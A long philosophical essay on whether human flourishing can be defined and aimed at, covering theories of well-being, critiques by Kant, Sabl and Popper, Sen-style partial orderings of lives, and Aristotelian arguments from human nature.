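# Human flourishing as an aim: whether it can be defined, and how to tell it from fashion, habit and local optima

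## What flourishing means and how one can be wrong about it

Human flourishing is living well as a human being over a whole life. The word is a common English translation of *eudaimonia*, the central Greek term in Aristotle's ethics. Flourishing may include more than good feeling, and some people argue that friendship, knowledge, worthwhile work or good character is part of it. Philosophers in Aristotle's tradition hold that people, and perhaps states, should aim at flourishing. Some psychologists have moved in the same direction. In 2011 Martin Seligman, a leading figure in positive psychology, suggested that his field should focus on positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment rather than on happiness.

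Critics doubt that anyone can define flourishing precisely enough to aim at it. They also suspect that much of what people call flourishing is just the taste of a class, the custom of a place, or the contentment of having got used to things. These are different complaints, but critics often shift from one to the other.

### The terms

Well-being is whatever makes a life go well for the person who lives it. A thing can be good without being good for the one who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer, whose serenity is good but not good for the painting. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally good, but whether giving it was good for the giver is still an open question. Many writers use "flourishing" as another word for well-being. *Well-Being* cautions that the word may bias the inquiry towards the idea that human beings, like plants,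 have a natural end to grow into. This is a reason to keep the two terms separate, because "flourishing" hints at an answer to a question that "well-being" leaves open, namely what is good for a person.

Most psychologists use "happiness" to mean a person's emotional condition, which includes their mood and the balance of pleasant and unpleasant feeling. In an older usage, "a happy life" means a life that goes well, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) attributes many disputes to writers confusing the two senses. Life satisfaction is different from both. It is a person's own judgement of how their life is going as a whole, which they can make even in a bad mood.

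Suffering is a strongly unpleasant state that the person wants to end, and physical pain is one source of it. Wanting it to end matters to the definition. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, held that every pain, in the sense that matters morally, is unwanted while it lasts, and is worse the more the person wants it gone. *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, by Heathwood, discusses a case Parfit used to support this view, in which people who have taken certain drugs report that the sensation feels the same but they no longer dislike it. Parfit thought we would call such a drug an effective painkiller.

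A life can score high on one of these and low on another. The research project Happiness and Well-Being describes a hypothetical medical researcher, driven and often stressed and frustrated, who is making important discoveries. She cares more about achieving worthwhile goals than about being happy. Her happiness is low, but her life satisfaction may well be high because she judges her life by its results. Whether she is flourishing depends on what one takes to be good for people.

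### Four theories of what is good for a person

Parfit sorted the answers into three families that are now standard: hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. Perfectionism usually counts as an objective list theory, but it has its own account of why things are good for us, and it is closest to the idea of flourishing.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. For Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century utilitarian, the value of a pleasure depended chiefly on its duration and intensity. On that view the researcher may not be doing well at all. Hedonism allows for ordinary mistakes, such as misremembering how last year felt or misjudging how a new job will feel, and some philosophers argue that people can misread even their present mood, especially anxiety. But it rules out harm that never affects experience. LSE's *Knowing What’s Good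 for You* describes Delphine, who is very happy and thoroughly deceived, and concludes that she deserves pity more than envy. A consistent hedonist must answer that the deception does not harm her if it changes nothing she feels. Robert Nozick made the same point against hedonism with his experience machine, a device that would supply any experiences one liked for the rest of one's life. He thought plugging in would be a great mistake. Hedonists can reply that our reluctance to plug in is an intuition, and that we might have such intuitions even if only pleasure benefits us, because caring about other things tends to bring people more pleasure.

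According to desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Parfit found that not every desire can count. If I hope that a stranger recovers from an illness, and he does so without my ever hearing of it, my life has hardly gone better. So he considered a narrower version that counts only desires about one's own life. People can still be wrong about whether they have got what they wanted, because, as Heathwood points out, a desire can be fulfilled without any feeling of fulfilment. Parfit's example is an exile who tried hard to be a good parent and never finds out that his children's lives have gone wrong through his mistakes. Desire theories have more trouble explaining how someone could be wrong about what to aim for, because on the simple view, the kind of life a person most deeply wants is good for them. An orphan who has trained as a monk since early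 childhood, for example, might turn down work outside as a cook or a gardener because he has no idea what either would be like. His life might still have gone better outside, but to say so, desire theorists have to appeal to what he would want if he knew more. That appeal raises another problem. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who, knowing all her options, wants above all to count blades of grass, and an informed-desire theorist seems bound to say that counting grass is the best life for her.

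An objective list theorist holds that certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Parfit's examples include rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge and the awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include being betrayed, deceived or deprived of liberty. On this view, a person can be wrong about the ends of life as well as the means, even while perfectly content, which is why many find such theories élitist. One reply is to compromise and hold that goods such as knowledge benefit only people who also enjoy or want them. Another, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a theory could be both élitist and true, and that believing it does not entitle anyone to run other people's lives. The list itself can also be wrong, because it rests on reflective judgements about what seems good, and these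 can be mistaken. Hedonists and desire theorists rely on such judgements too.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) distinguishes a broad sense of perfectionism, which just lists goods such as knowledge and the achievement of difficult goals, from a narrower one, which grounds them in human nature. In the narrower sense, used here, a good life develops the capacities central to being human. Aristotle's version starts from reason as the characteristic human activity. A perfectionist will probably admire the researcher, who is using her abilities to the full. Perfectionism also allows for variety, since one person may do best at sculpture and another at physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) observes that, on this view, some ways of living will lack value for human beings even if those who live them embrace them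 fully. Whole populations could then be wrong about their good by neglecting a capacity that none of them has learned to miss. Perfectionists can also be wrong about which capacities are central, and it is disputed whether any account of human nature can support a theory of the good life.

### Vagueness, disagreement and error

A concept is vague when it has no sharp boundary. "Tall" is vague because no particular millimetre makes a man of middling height tall. Flourishing is surely vague in this way, and life satisfaction is similarly loose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on happiness notes that a person's values may not settle how good a life must be to count as "good enough". Of two people with the same values, one might reasonably be satisfied with a life she rates at two out of ten, while the other might hold out for a nine. Some cases are still clear, since a life of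 unbroken agony is bad for the person living it under any standard of "good enough".

People with definite views may also disagree about what belongs in a good life. The same entry gives the example of Genghis Khan. Someone who thinks well-being is getting what you want may say he had a splendid life, while someone who thinks doing evil makes the evildoer's own life worse will say he did not. Some disputes of this kind are merely verbal, as when one person means a mood and the other a life that goes well. In others, both people can be right, because the researcher's life and a gardener's may be good in ways that can't be ranked on a common scale. The dispute over Genghis Khan fits neither description, and if both people mean the same thing by a good life, one of them is mistaken.

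Finally, people can be wrong about flourishing even when they define it precisely and all agree. Suppose a whole society agrees, in exact terms, that the best life is one of conquest. If there are facts about what is good for people, everyone in that society may be wrong, and their agreement will make the mistake harder to notice. Vagueness and disagreement don't by themselves show that there is nothing to be wrong about, though critics of flourishing often argue that they do. Doctors disagree about where illness begins, for example, and patients still mistake an illness for good health. But even if people can be wrong about their own lives, it doesn't follow that any outsider knows better.

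### The contented lawyer

Suppose a lawyer has a prestigious job and works ten hours a day, seven days a week. Her mood is good on most days, and when a friend asks how her life is going, she says "very well" and means it.

She may be right. "Happiness and Well-Being" contrasts an "achiever" way of living, which it associates with New York, with the "enjoyer" way of New Orleans, and argues that one can defend either on any of the main theories. A hedonist could point to the long-run pleasures of accomplishment, and a perfectionist to the skill her cases require. But defenders of these theories would also ask how most of the seventy hours feel, whether she would still want this life if she knew several others from experience, what has become of her friendships, and which of her abilities she has not used since she was twenty-five.

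Her contentment could mislead her in at least four ways. In each, she approves of her life because of something other than its merits. That alone doesn't show that she is wrong, since people often reach true beliefs in unreliable ways. For her to be wrong, her life must also be worse than another life she could have, alone or with others.

Fashion is the tendency to value a thing because other people currently admire it. Fashion would have misled the lawyer only if her contentment depended on her profession's current standing. Her pleasure in the job would then fade if people came to admire surgeons or company founders instead, even if her cases, colleagues and hours stayed the same. The work would also have to offer little else that justified what she gives up for it. If arguing hard cases well is good for her regardless, then fashion merely led her to something worth having.

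A class norm is a standard that one social class sets for its own members but treats as a standard for human life in general. It can outlast many fashions. If the lawyer's judgement reflects a class norm, she approves of long hours and high position because people of her background regard them as what a successful person has, and anything less as a comedown. People from other backgrounds who knew just as much about her life would tend not to share her judgement, and she would hold it less strongly if she stopped caring about her place among her peers. Philosophers' judgements may reflect class norms too. Parfit's list of things that might be bad for us includes taking aesthetic pleasure in what is in fact ugly, and a reader may fairly ask whose taste determines what is ugly.

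Habit can make a person like a way of living, or stop noticing its drawbacks, because she has lived that way for years. Heathwood imagines a case that isolates this effect, though he uses it to ask which desires should count when we compare two lives. A billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which attracts you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them all and stop missing what you left. Your later contentment would be real but poor evidence that the move was good for you. For habit to explain the lawyer's case, ten years at the office must have acted on her much as the pill would, so that she would have grown equally content with almost any bearable routine. That is a strong condition. Years of practice can also teach people to appreciate what a beginner cannot see, and then their contentment comes from having discovered something good. Adaptive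 preferences are similar to habit, but they are shaped by a shortage of options, and the lawyer has had more options than most people.

The last source of error, a local optimum, can mislead her even if her standards are her own. A local optimum is a way of living that is better than every small or solitary departure from it, but worse than some more distant alternative. Suppose she cuts her week to sixty hours. She loses the interesting cases, and the evenings she gains are too few and irregular for her to commit to anything else. She then tries going home at six when no one else does, and her clients gradually move to colleagues who stay. She concludes that her present arrangement is best, and she is right that it is better than every change she has tried. A different career, or a firm in which everyone worked forty hours, might still suit her better. She is at a local optimum only if the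 small changes really make her life worse, the distant one would really improve it, and something keeps her from reaching it or finding out what it is like. Her lack of regret would not settle the matter because, as Parfit argued, a person may be glad throughout her life that she chose it even though another life would have satisfied stronger desires and left her gladder still.

These possibilities need different tests. A year away from the office might weaken the habit, but it would do little to expose a class norm if she spent it among other lawyers. If she alone took the year off, it could not show what a forty-hour week for the whole firm would be like. The evidence includes conceptual argument, claims about human nature, the choices people would make if fully informed, and what they report about their own suffering, happiness and lives. It also includes flourishing questionnaires, comparisons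 between classes and cultures, the testimony of people who have adapted to hard circumstances, and trials in which people live another way.

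## Is the idea precise enough to aim at?

At the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compares people who know the highest good to archers who can see their target. He says nearly everyone agrees that the highest good is *eudaimonia* and that the word means living well and doing well, but they disagree about what living well is. Many people say pleasure, wealth or honour, and the wise say something else. The same person may even change his answer, naming health when ill and money when poor. If people agree only on the word, a person or government that resolves to promote flourishing has not yet chosen a target.

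### Kant, Sidgwick and two rival lists

Immanuel Kant gave this worry its best-known form in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). His term, translated into English as "happiness", means the greatest possible well-being in one's present and every future condition. He argued that everyone wants this, but nobody can say definitely and consistently what they want. Riches may bring anxiety and envy on a person. Knowledge may only make him see more sharply the evils he can't avoid. A long life might be a long misery, and poor health has often kept people from excesses that good health would have allowed. A person would have to know everything to be certain what would make him happy. Kant concluded that no rule for becoming happy can command us as a moral law does, and that we have only counsels, such as thrift, politeness and restraint, which experience shows to be best on average.

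Most of these examples are about foresight. We understand what went wrong for the rich man because we already count anxiety and envy as bad for him. Someone could know exactly what a good life is and still fail to predict which career leads to one, just as a doctor may know what would count as a cure without knowing which drug will produce it. But Kant also argued that the content of happiness is unclear because it is the idea of a whole. Wealth, knowledge, health and long life each attract us separately, and the idea gives us no way to decide how much of one to give up for another. This is a serious problem for flourishing, and it gets worse the more goods a theory includes. Yet Kant concedes in his counsels that experience can show restraint is good for people on average, and if it can, the idea must have enough content for experience to bear on it.

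Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought that the popular view that the ultimate good is virtue was circular (*The Methods of Ethics*, Book III, chapter XIV). Anyone who holds it has to say what virtue requires, and Sidgwick had already argued at length that common-sense morality can't settle this exactly without relying on some idea of the good. For example, a generous person gives others what is good for them. If only virtue, such as generosity, is good for them, she can give them only the chance to be generous, and they can do no more for anyone else. Eventually someone has to receive something worth having for another reason, such as a meal.

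Sidgwick was right that it is circular to define the good only by virtue and virtue only by the good. An objective list theorist can avoid this circle, because we can recognise friendship or knowledge without first having a theory of virtue. Aristotle tried to avoid it by explaining the virtues in terms of what is characteristic of human beings, and whether that works depends on what we can learn from human nature. Sidgwick identified the good with desirable consciousness, by which he meant pleasure. Pleasure is more definite than virtue, though he devoted a chapter of the same book to the difficulty of comparing pleasures.

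A clear list of goods can still be useless as a common aim, because other people have different lists. In *Whose Flourishing?*, Sabl (2013) made this point against the sociologist Philip Gorski, who had proposed that social scientists could discover what flourishing is by observation. Sabl compared the lists of two philosophers who call themselves Aristotelians. Martha Nussbaum's list includes life, health, bodily integrity, imagination and thought, emotional attachment, practical reason, affiliation with others, the protection of other species, play and political voice. John Finnis, in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), lists life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion.

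The two lists have a good deal in common as written, but Sabl points out that they differ more once the two philosophers explain what they mean. Nussbaum reads practical reason largely as freedom of conscience, and she gives much space to bodily health and protection from discrimination. Finnis, who writes in the Catholic tradition of natural law, says little about the needs and pleasures of the body. He considers religion central to human life, whereas Nussbaum includes only the freedom to practise it. Sabl traces the difference to the question of whether human beings have souls with needs of their own. He argues that we can't properly judge a life without taking a side on that question, and that no observation will settle it.

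Sabl argues that accounts of flourishing lose depth as they gain agreement. An account that offers real insight says something that could be wrong, and some people will reply that it is wrong. If nobody objects to it, it is probably a truism. For example, the young Marx thought that selling one's labour for wages was dehumanising in itself, and few researchers would want to build that into a measure of flourishing. Émile Durkheim treated suicide as a sign of social breakdown, but if we measured flourishing by how rare suicide is, the figures Sabl found for 2011 would imply that the Greeks were flourishing five times as much as the French. Sabl compares the hope of grounding social science in a shared view of flourishing to the hope of building a perpetual motion machine.

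Sabl claims only that the two lists can't both be fully right. So his argument is about whether a profession or a state can share the aim, and it has much less force against a single person. A Catholic who finds Finnis convincing can try to live by Finnis's list even if Nussbaum disagrees with it. Agreement can also become easier over time. People once disputed fiercely whether girls benefit from long schooling. Today the United Nations counts the schooling of girls and boys alike in its Human Development Index, which combines income, life expectancy and education, and Sabl himself treats those three indicators as widely agreed.

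### Starting from evils instead

Even Sabl allows that some judgements need no theory of the good life. Any careful observer can tell that a person is starving, injured, in prison or under torture, and that these states are bad. He thinks this is enough to support some basic rights and what he calls, following the political theorist Michael Walzer, a "thin" politics that forbids such things as aggressive war, genocide and deliberate famine.

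Karl Popper had already based a programme on this kind of agreement. In *Utopia and Violence*, Popper (1948) attacked the idea that political action is rational only if we first decide what the ideal society would be and then work towards it. He argued that we can't use science to choose between two ideals, and often can't use argument either. But an ideal society takes a long time to build, and its builders will waste their sacrifices unless the goal stays fixed. They therefore have a motive to crush rival ideals and silence critics. They also have to stop their own followers from changing their minds, because if the goal changes, earlier steps may turn out to have led in the wrong direction.

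Popper recommended that governments work to remove concrete evils, for example by guaranteeing everyone a minimum income and building hospitals to fight disease, and leave the pursuit of happiness to private efforts. He thought it a plain fact that people agree more easily about the worst evils of their society than about an ideal one. He argued that evils exist now and the people experiencing them can tell the rest of us what they are like, whereas we know ideal goods only from dreams, including those of poets and prophets. *Ethical Foundations of Popper's Philosophy* (1995) quotes a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* in which he wrote that ethical demands become clearer when we put them negatively, as demands to eliminate suffering rather than to promote happiness.

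The American sociologist Barrington Moore drew a similar contrast in the title of a chapter, *On the Unity of Misery and the Diversity of Happiness* (1972). The title means that much the same things make people miserable everywhere, while they find happiness in very different ways. *The Dialectic of Decency*, Kateb's review of Moore's 1978 book *Injustice*, describes how Moore later searched historical and anthropological writing for conditions that nearly all societies regard as wrong. The shared judgements he found were mostly negative ones, about what is unjust or indecent.

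This gives Popper's claim some support, but Kateb doubts that it proves as much as Moore thought. Moore assumed that if very different cultures agree that something is wrong, then it is wrong, and Kateb replies that a widespread opinion can still be mistaken. Moore even hinted that almost all poor people accept inequality, as long as rewards bear some relation to work and nobody except a slacker is left to suffer. An egalitarian would not think that settles the matter. Moore also admitted that he could find no clear line between condemning something and aspiring to something better. The German workers he studied wanted to keep some good they had once had, or to gain a new advantage, and above all they wanted others to treat them as people with feelings. When a worker complains of humiliation, the complaint implies a view of how people ought to live together.

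Suffering is also probably no more precise an idea than flourishing. Suffering must be both strongly unpleasant and unwanted, but "strongly" has no exact boundary. A toothache can grow from a nuisance into agony with no exact minute at which suffering begins. It can also be unclear whether a state is unwanted. A widow may find her grief almost unbearable but not want to be rid of it, because she thinks it is the right response to her loss. People can also make mistakes when they report their own suffering. These problems matter little to Popper's programme, because there are plenty of clear cases to work on. But defenders of flourishing can point to clear cases too. Hardly any theory will rank the life of an ill, lonely and illiterate child above that of a healthy child who has friends and can read.

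Popper's aim of reducing suffering still has one advantage, which is that suffering is partly defined by the judgment of the person in it, who wants it to end. Flourishing isn't defined that way, since even the contented lawyer may be wrong about her life.

But this advantage covers only part of Popper's own list. He wanted governments to fight illiteracy as they fight crime, but people in a village where nobody reads may not miss reading. To call their illiteracy an evil, we have to believe that reading would be good for them. Popper also mentions people who love violence and would find a life without it shallow and trivial. He uses this example to show that science can't decide between ends, but it also shows that people can disagree about whether something is an evil.

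Popper tells us to choose the most urgent evil and to avoid creating worse ones. That requires ranking evils, which is harder than identifying them. Some rankings need no view of the good, such as that two days of a migraine are worse than one. But a health service might have to choose between relieving chronic pain in a thousand people and preventing a hundred from going blind. Blindness need not hurt, so to say how bad it is, we have to say what people do with their sight and how much those things matter. Early death is an even clearer case. A painless death in one's sleep at twenty is a disaster mainly because of the life it cuts off.

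If we ignored what people lose, we would reach conclusions that almost nobody accepts. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that a ruler whose only aim was to minimise suffering ought to kill everyone painlessly if he could. Besides reducing suffering, Popper wanted every person to have the right to arrange their own life, as far as this is compatible with the same right for others. That is an ideal about how people should live, though a modest one that leaves most of the details to them.

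### How much precision an aim needs

Aristotle knew that his account was inexact, and he thought it should be. He says an educated person looks for as much precision as the subject allows, so it is as much a mistake to demand proofs from a public speaker as to accept merely plausible arguments from a mathematician. In ethics we should expect conclusions that hold roughly and for the most part. Taken alone, this could excuse any amount of vagueness, but Aristotle also ties precision to purpose. A carpenter and a geometer are both interested in right angles, but the carpenter needs only as much exactness as his work requires. So we can't say whether the idea of flourishing is precise enough until we know what someone wants to use it for.

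Nussbaum left her list vague on purpose. In the early 1990s she called it a "thick vague" conception of the good, thick because it covers many parts of life and vague because each society can fill in the details. She later gave an example from free speech law. Germany bans Holocaust denial and the United States does not, and she thought both policies might be reasonable given the countries' histories. Her list still rules some things out, since no reading of "political voice" allows a government to jail its critics. She also holds that everyone should reach a minimum level of each item, and that more of one can't make up for a lack of another.

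This answers the complaint that the items are imprecise, but it does little to resolve the dispute with Finnis. One can word "religion" loosely enough to cover many faiths, but looser wording would only hide the disagreement about whether the list should include religion itself or just the freedom to practise it.

Officials who want to improve people's lives can't wait for philosophers to settle such quarrels. In a liberal democracy, they may not be entitled to take a side either, since they would be imposing their view of the good life on everyone else. Several philosophers have therefore looked for a way to guide policy without relying on any theory of well-being. Hersch argues in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* that they have all failed.

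Daniel Hausman proposes treating people's choices as evidence of what is good for them, provided that they have true beliefs about their options, are competent judges of their own good, and are choosing for their own benefit. He relies on platitudes about well-being to judge when these conditions hold. Hersch replies that similar platitudes would sometimes support other measures, such as people's reports of how they feel, and that when two measures favor different policies, we can't use the platitudes to choose between them.

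Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius suggest that policy-makers should follow people's own values about what makes their lives go well, on the grounds that people tend not to be radically mistaken about this. Hersch asks how anyone could know that without some standard of what is really good for people. Haybron and Tiberius could limit their proposal to goods that every major theory accepts, such as health and freedom from suffering, but then any of those theories would guide policy just as well.

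Hersch proposes a compromise that he admits is not strictly true. It combines one central commitment from each of three families of theory. Hedonism and similar views supply the requirement that only a person's experiences count, desire theories the requirement that she endorses them, and objective list theories the requirement that what she experiences is really happening. For policy purposes, he therefore takes well-being to consist of "endorsed veridical experiences". He compares this to three friends who settle on watching volleyball because one loves ball games, one dislikes physical contact and one prefers team sports.

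Supporters of each theory have to give something up. A hedonist can no longer count the pleasures of Delphine, the happy but thoroughly deceived woman from the last section. A desire theorist can no longer count successes that the person never learns about, as when a scientist's work leads to a cure and she never hears of it. Hersch thinks this second result is reasonable. I think a more serious limitation is that the account may not detect the mistakes that worry critics of flourishing. The contented lawyer wins her cases, enjoys winning them, and endorses the life they belong to. Unless we add conditions on what counts as endorsement, her seventy-hour week passes the test even if she approves of it only because of fashion or habit.

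Hersch also considers how much guidance an account of well-being should give. Officials might only be able to use it to rule out some policies. Using it to identify the single best policy is probably too much to expect, he thinks. Many practical decisions fall between these extremes, where we have several options and want to know which are better than others.

### Comparing lives without exact weights

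The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed a way to compare lives without choosing a single way of weighing goods against each other. If several weightings seem reasonable and all of them rank one life above another, we can say that the first life is better. If they conflict, we leave the comparison open. The result is called a partial ordering. Sen thought a comparison could stay open either because we lack information that might later settle it or because the idea itself is ambiguous. In the second case, an accurate account of the idea should preserve the ambiguity.

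We can use this method without knowing what the best life is. Sen remarks in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that we can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the highest. This also weakens Popper's objection, which was aimed at people who insist on describing the ideal society before they act.

Suppose, for example, that only two things matter in a life, achievement and friendship, and that we can score both. Life A scores 9 for achievement and 2 for friendship, or (9, 2). Life B is (6, 6) and life C is (5, 5). Let *w* be the weight of achievement and 1 − *w* the weight of friendship, so that a life scoring (*x*, *y*) is worth *wx* + (1 − *w*)*y*. People disagree about *w* but all accept that it lies between 0.3 and 0.7.

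B is better than C at every weight, because B is always worth 6 and C is always worth 5. A is worth 2 + 7*w*, so it is better than B only if *w* is greater than 4/7, or about 0.57. Some reasonable weights are above that and some are below, so we can't say whether A or B is better. The aim is vague, but under it someone living life C should still move to life B if she can.

Suppose someone dislikes the gap and fixes *w* at 0.7, which is within the accepted range and makes every comparison definite. She then looks for the life with the highest score and finds E (14, 0), a life of extraordinary achievement and no friends. At her weight, E scores 9.8 and B only 6. But if the true weight is 0.3, E scores 4.2, and she has given up a better life for it.

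Choosing E could be defended as a reasonable bet, because in the middle of the range, where *w* is 0.5, E is worth 7, still more than B. But if she keeps searching, she may find F, which scores (20, −10). The negative score means that this person's relationships are actively bad for them. At 0.7 she will prefer F even to E.

| Life | Achievement, friendship | Worth if *w* = 0.3 | Worth if *w* = 0.5 | Worth if *w* = 0.7 |
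|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 2 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| B | 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 14, 0 | 4.2 | 7 | 9.8 |
| F | 20, −10 | −1 | 5 | 11 |

F is worse than B even in the middle of the range, and when *w* is 0.3 it is worse than nothing. The harder she searches with *w* fixed at 0.7, the more likely she is to find a life with a great deal of achievement and very little else. The worth of such lives also depends most on *w*, the number she had the least justification for fixing. So a vague aim can be good enough for comparing lives but unsafe to maximise.

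To be more careful, she could prefer lives that do reasonably well at every weight in the range, which would favour B. Or she could follow Nussbaum and insist on a minimum of each good, which would rule out both E and F. Public bodies face the same choice when they combine several goods into one number. Sabl reports that the UN Development Programme lets people change the weights in its index online, and that the country rankings change greatly when they do. A government could use such a tool to see which comparisons hold under every reasonable set of weights, and rely only on those.

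Even then, the result depends on who decided which weights were reasonable. B beats C at any weight, since it is better in both respects. E beats A at every weight in the proposed range, 0.3 to 0.7, but at 0.2 the order reverses, and A is worth 3.4 to E's 2.8. If everyone who set the range belonged to a profession that prizes achievement, their agreement that E is better than A might reflect only the norms of that profession.

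## Deriving flourishing from human nature

Philosophers in Aristotle's tradition have hoped to base a standard for comparing lives on human nature, which no profession or generation chose. We already judge other animals' lives this way. A zookeeper can tell that a chimpanzee raised alone in a small cage is badly off, even if it eats well and never tries to leave, because she knows how chimpanzees normally live. If human beings also have a characteristic way of living, we could use it to check what people admire or have got used to. The contented lawyer might then be wrong to think her seventy-hour week is good for her, regardless of her mood or her colleagues' opinions.

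Deriving flourishing from human nature works only if we can find out what human nature is without relying on the opinions we want to check. Human nature must also bear on what is good for an individual, not only on what is typical of the species.

### The function argument

Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, admits that it sounds like a platitude to call *eudaimonia* the highest good, and he looks for a clearer account in the function of a human being. His argument in Book I, chapter 7, runs roughly as follows:

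1. If something has a function, or characteristic activity, its good lies in that activity. The good of a flute player, as a flute player, lies in playing.
2. Human beings have a function. Carpenters and tanners have one, and so do eyes, hands and feet, so it would be strange if a human being as a whole had none.
3. This function must be peculiar to humans. Plants also feed and grow, and horses and oxen also perceive. What remains is an active life that involves reason.
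4. A good member of a kind does the same thing as any other member, but does it well. A lyre player plays the lyre, and a good lyre player plays it well.
5. To do something well is to do it with the excellence, or virtue, that belongs to it.
6. The human good is therefore activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, over a complete life. If there are several virtues, it is activity in accordance with the best and most complete.

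By "soul" Aristotle means whatever makes a living thing alive, so the argument doesn't depend on an afterlife.

The examples in step 2 give little support to the claim that human beings have a function. Carpentry has a purpose because people took it up for one, and an eye is useful to the animal that sees with it, but it isn't obvious that a whole human being is for anything. Defenders of Aristotle reply that a function may just be the activity by which a kind of thing lives, rather than a purpose. Human beings could then have a function even if nobody designed them.

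Step 3 is harder to defend. Bernard Williams pointed out in *Morality* (1972) that human beings are also peculiar in making fire, having sex regardless of the season and killing things for fun. And if we discovered another species that reasons as we do, reason would no longer be peculiar to us, but it would be odd to conclude that thinking had stopped being good for us. A better argument, which doesn't require reason to be unique to us, is that reason shapes everything else people do. We eat, as horses do, but we also plan meals, trade recipes and keep fasts.

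The most important step in the argument is from what is distinctive of human beings to what is good for them. Castiglia and Cohen, in *Nicomachean Ethics 1.7*, draw a general rule from Aristotle's examples: if a thing has a function as the kind of thing it is, its well-being is performing that function as well as possible. But a sharp knife cuts well, and cutting does the knife no good. A soldier who dies holding a bridge may be an excellent human being, but we can still ask whether dying there was good for him. Aristotelians can answer that living things, unlike knives, have a good of their own. An oak with deep, healthy roots is a good specimen and is also doing well. This is convincing for oaks, but the soldier's case shows that a human being may be excellent without doing well.

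Even if we accept every step, the conclusion leaves much open. Most translators render the Greek word *logos* as "reason", but the translation titled *Happiness as the Goal of Human Life* uses "reason or speech". A swindler may be brilliant at both. The reference to virtue rules him out, but the function argument doesn't establish what the virtues are. Aristotle calls his result an outline and expects others to fill in the details over time.

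### Judging an individual by its kind

Michael Thompson, an American philosopher, approached the problem by looking at how we describe living things. The statement "the domestic cat has four legs" is true even though some cats have three. Such statements needn't be true of most members of a species. Thompson gives the example that the mayfly breeds shortly before dying, although most mayflies die long before they could breed. If we combine a statement about the kind with a fact about an individual, we get an evaluation. Cats have four legs and this cat has three, so something is wrong with it.

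In *Natural Goodness* (2001), the British philosopher Philippa Foot applied this pattern to human character. A wolf that eats with the pack but takes no part in the hunt is defective, because wolves live by hunting together. Human beings live by cooperating too, and often have to rely on one another's word. Foot concluded that someone who breaks promises whenever it suits him has a defect of the same general kind. She didn't think every typical feature matters in this way. A patch of colour on a bird's head would be irrelevant if it played no part in how the bird lives.

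Rosalind Hursthouse made the standard more explicit in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). She argued that we assess a social animal by whether its parts, behaviour and feelings serve four ends: its own survival, the continuance of its species, its characteristic enjoyments and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of its group. She applied the same ends to human character traits. For example, some moralists say that we should care about strangers as much as our own children. Hursthouse thought they needed to explain how a species without special attachments could raise its young and keep its societies together. Asking for that explanation tests a moral ideal independently of whether it is fashionable.

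But Hursthouse also thought that humans, unlike wolves, have no single characteristic way of pursuing these ends. Instead, we characteristically do what we can rightly see we have reason to do. An observer who recorded everything people do and everything they believe they have reason to do would still need a further standard to judge which of those beliefs are right.

Von Kriegstein points out in *Perfection and Success* that these philosophers study what it is to be good of one's kind, rather than well-being, and that they regard human nature as an evaluative idea from the start. This brings back the problem of the soldier on the bridge, which Foot took seriously. She discussed people whom the Nazis executed for resisting, and suggested that they gave up happy lives by refusing to go along, but that in another sense they could not have been happy if they had given in. Someone who doubts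 that virtue always benefits the virtuous person will probably not accept the second claim.

### Hurka's test for essential properties

The philosopher Thomas Hurka tried to build a theory of the good life on a description of human nature that contains no values. In *Perfectionism* (1993), he looked for properties that a being could not lack and still be human. He took this idea of essence from Saul Kripke, who argued that nothing could be gold without having gold's atomic number. Many essential properties are useless for ethics because stones have them too, such as occupying space, so Hurka kept only those that nothing but a living thing could have. He thought these included a functioning human body, theoretical rationality (used to form beliefs) and practical rationality (used to make and carry out plans).

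This avoids the uniqueness problem, since an essential property may belong to other species too, but it has trouble with exceptions. A baby born with brain damage so severe that she will never form a plan is still human. Thompson's approach handles her case better, because statements about a kind allow for exceptions.

According to von Kriegstein, a theory like Hurka's starts from the perfectionist principle that developing and exercising our central capacities is good for us. For the theory to work, its defenders must say which capacities are central and what developing and exercising them amounts to, ideally without making further value judgements. For instance, Hurka understands the excellent use of theoretical rationality as having many true, justified beliefs that are related in complex ways, which seems to explain why knowledge is good for us.

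One can still ask why developing our essence should be good for us. Gwen Bradford, in *Problems for Perfectionism* (2017), calls this the deep problem and replies that every theory of well-being faces a similar one. For example, a hedonist may have little to say about why pleasure is good. This is a fair defence of perfectionism as a theory, but it gives a satisfied hedonist no reason to change his life, because he can reject the perfectionist's starting point as easily as the perfectionist can reject his.

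### Where the list of capacities comes from

In *Essence and Perfection* (1999), Philip Kitcher argued that this kind of perfectionism faces a dilemma. If we choose the essential properties because we already think they are worth developing, the ideal comes from our existing values and human nature adds nothing. If we choose them by a neutral scientific test, we may end up with an absurd ideal. For example, even if biologists concluded that metabolism and gene copying best explain human life, it would not follow that the best life consists of eating a lot or frequently donating sperm.

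Von Kriegstein sets out several replies perfectionists can make when their theory seems to give the wrong list of goods. They can accept the odd result. They can say that perfectionism explains only some goods, although this won't help if the theory counts too much as good. Or they can revise their account of human nature to avoid the result. Hurka restricts human nature to properties of living things, which excludes the silliest candidates but doesn't clearly exclude metabolism or reproduction.

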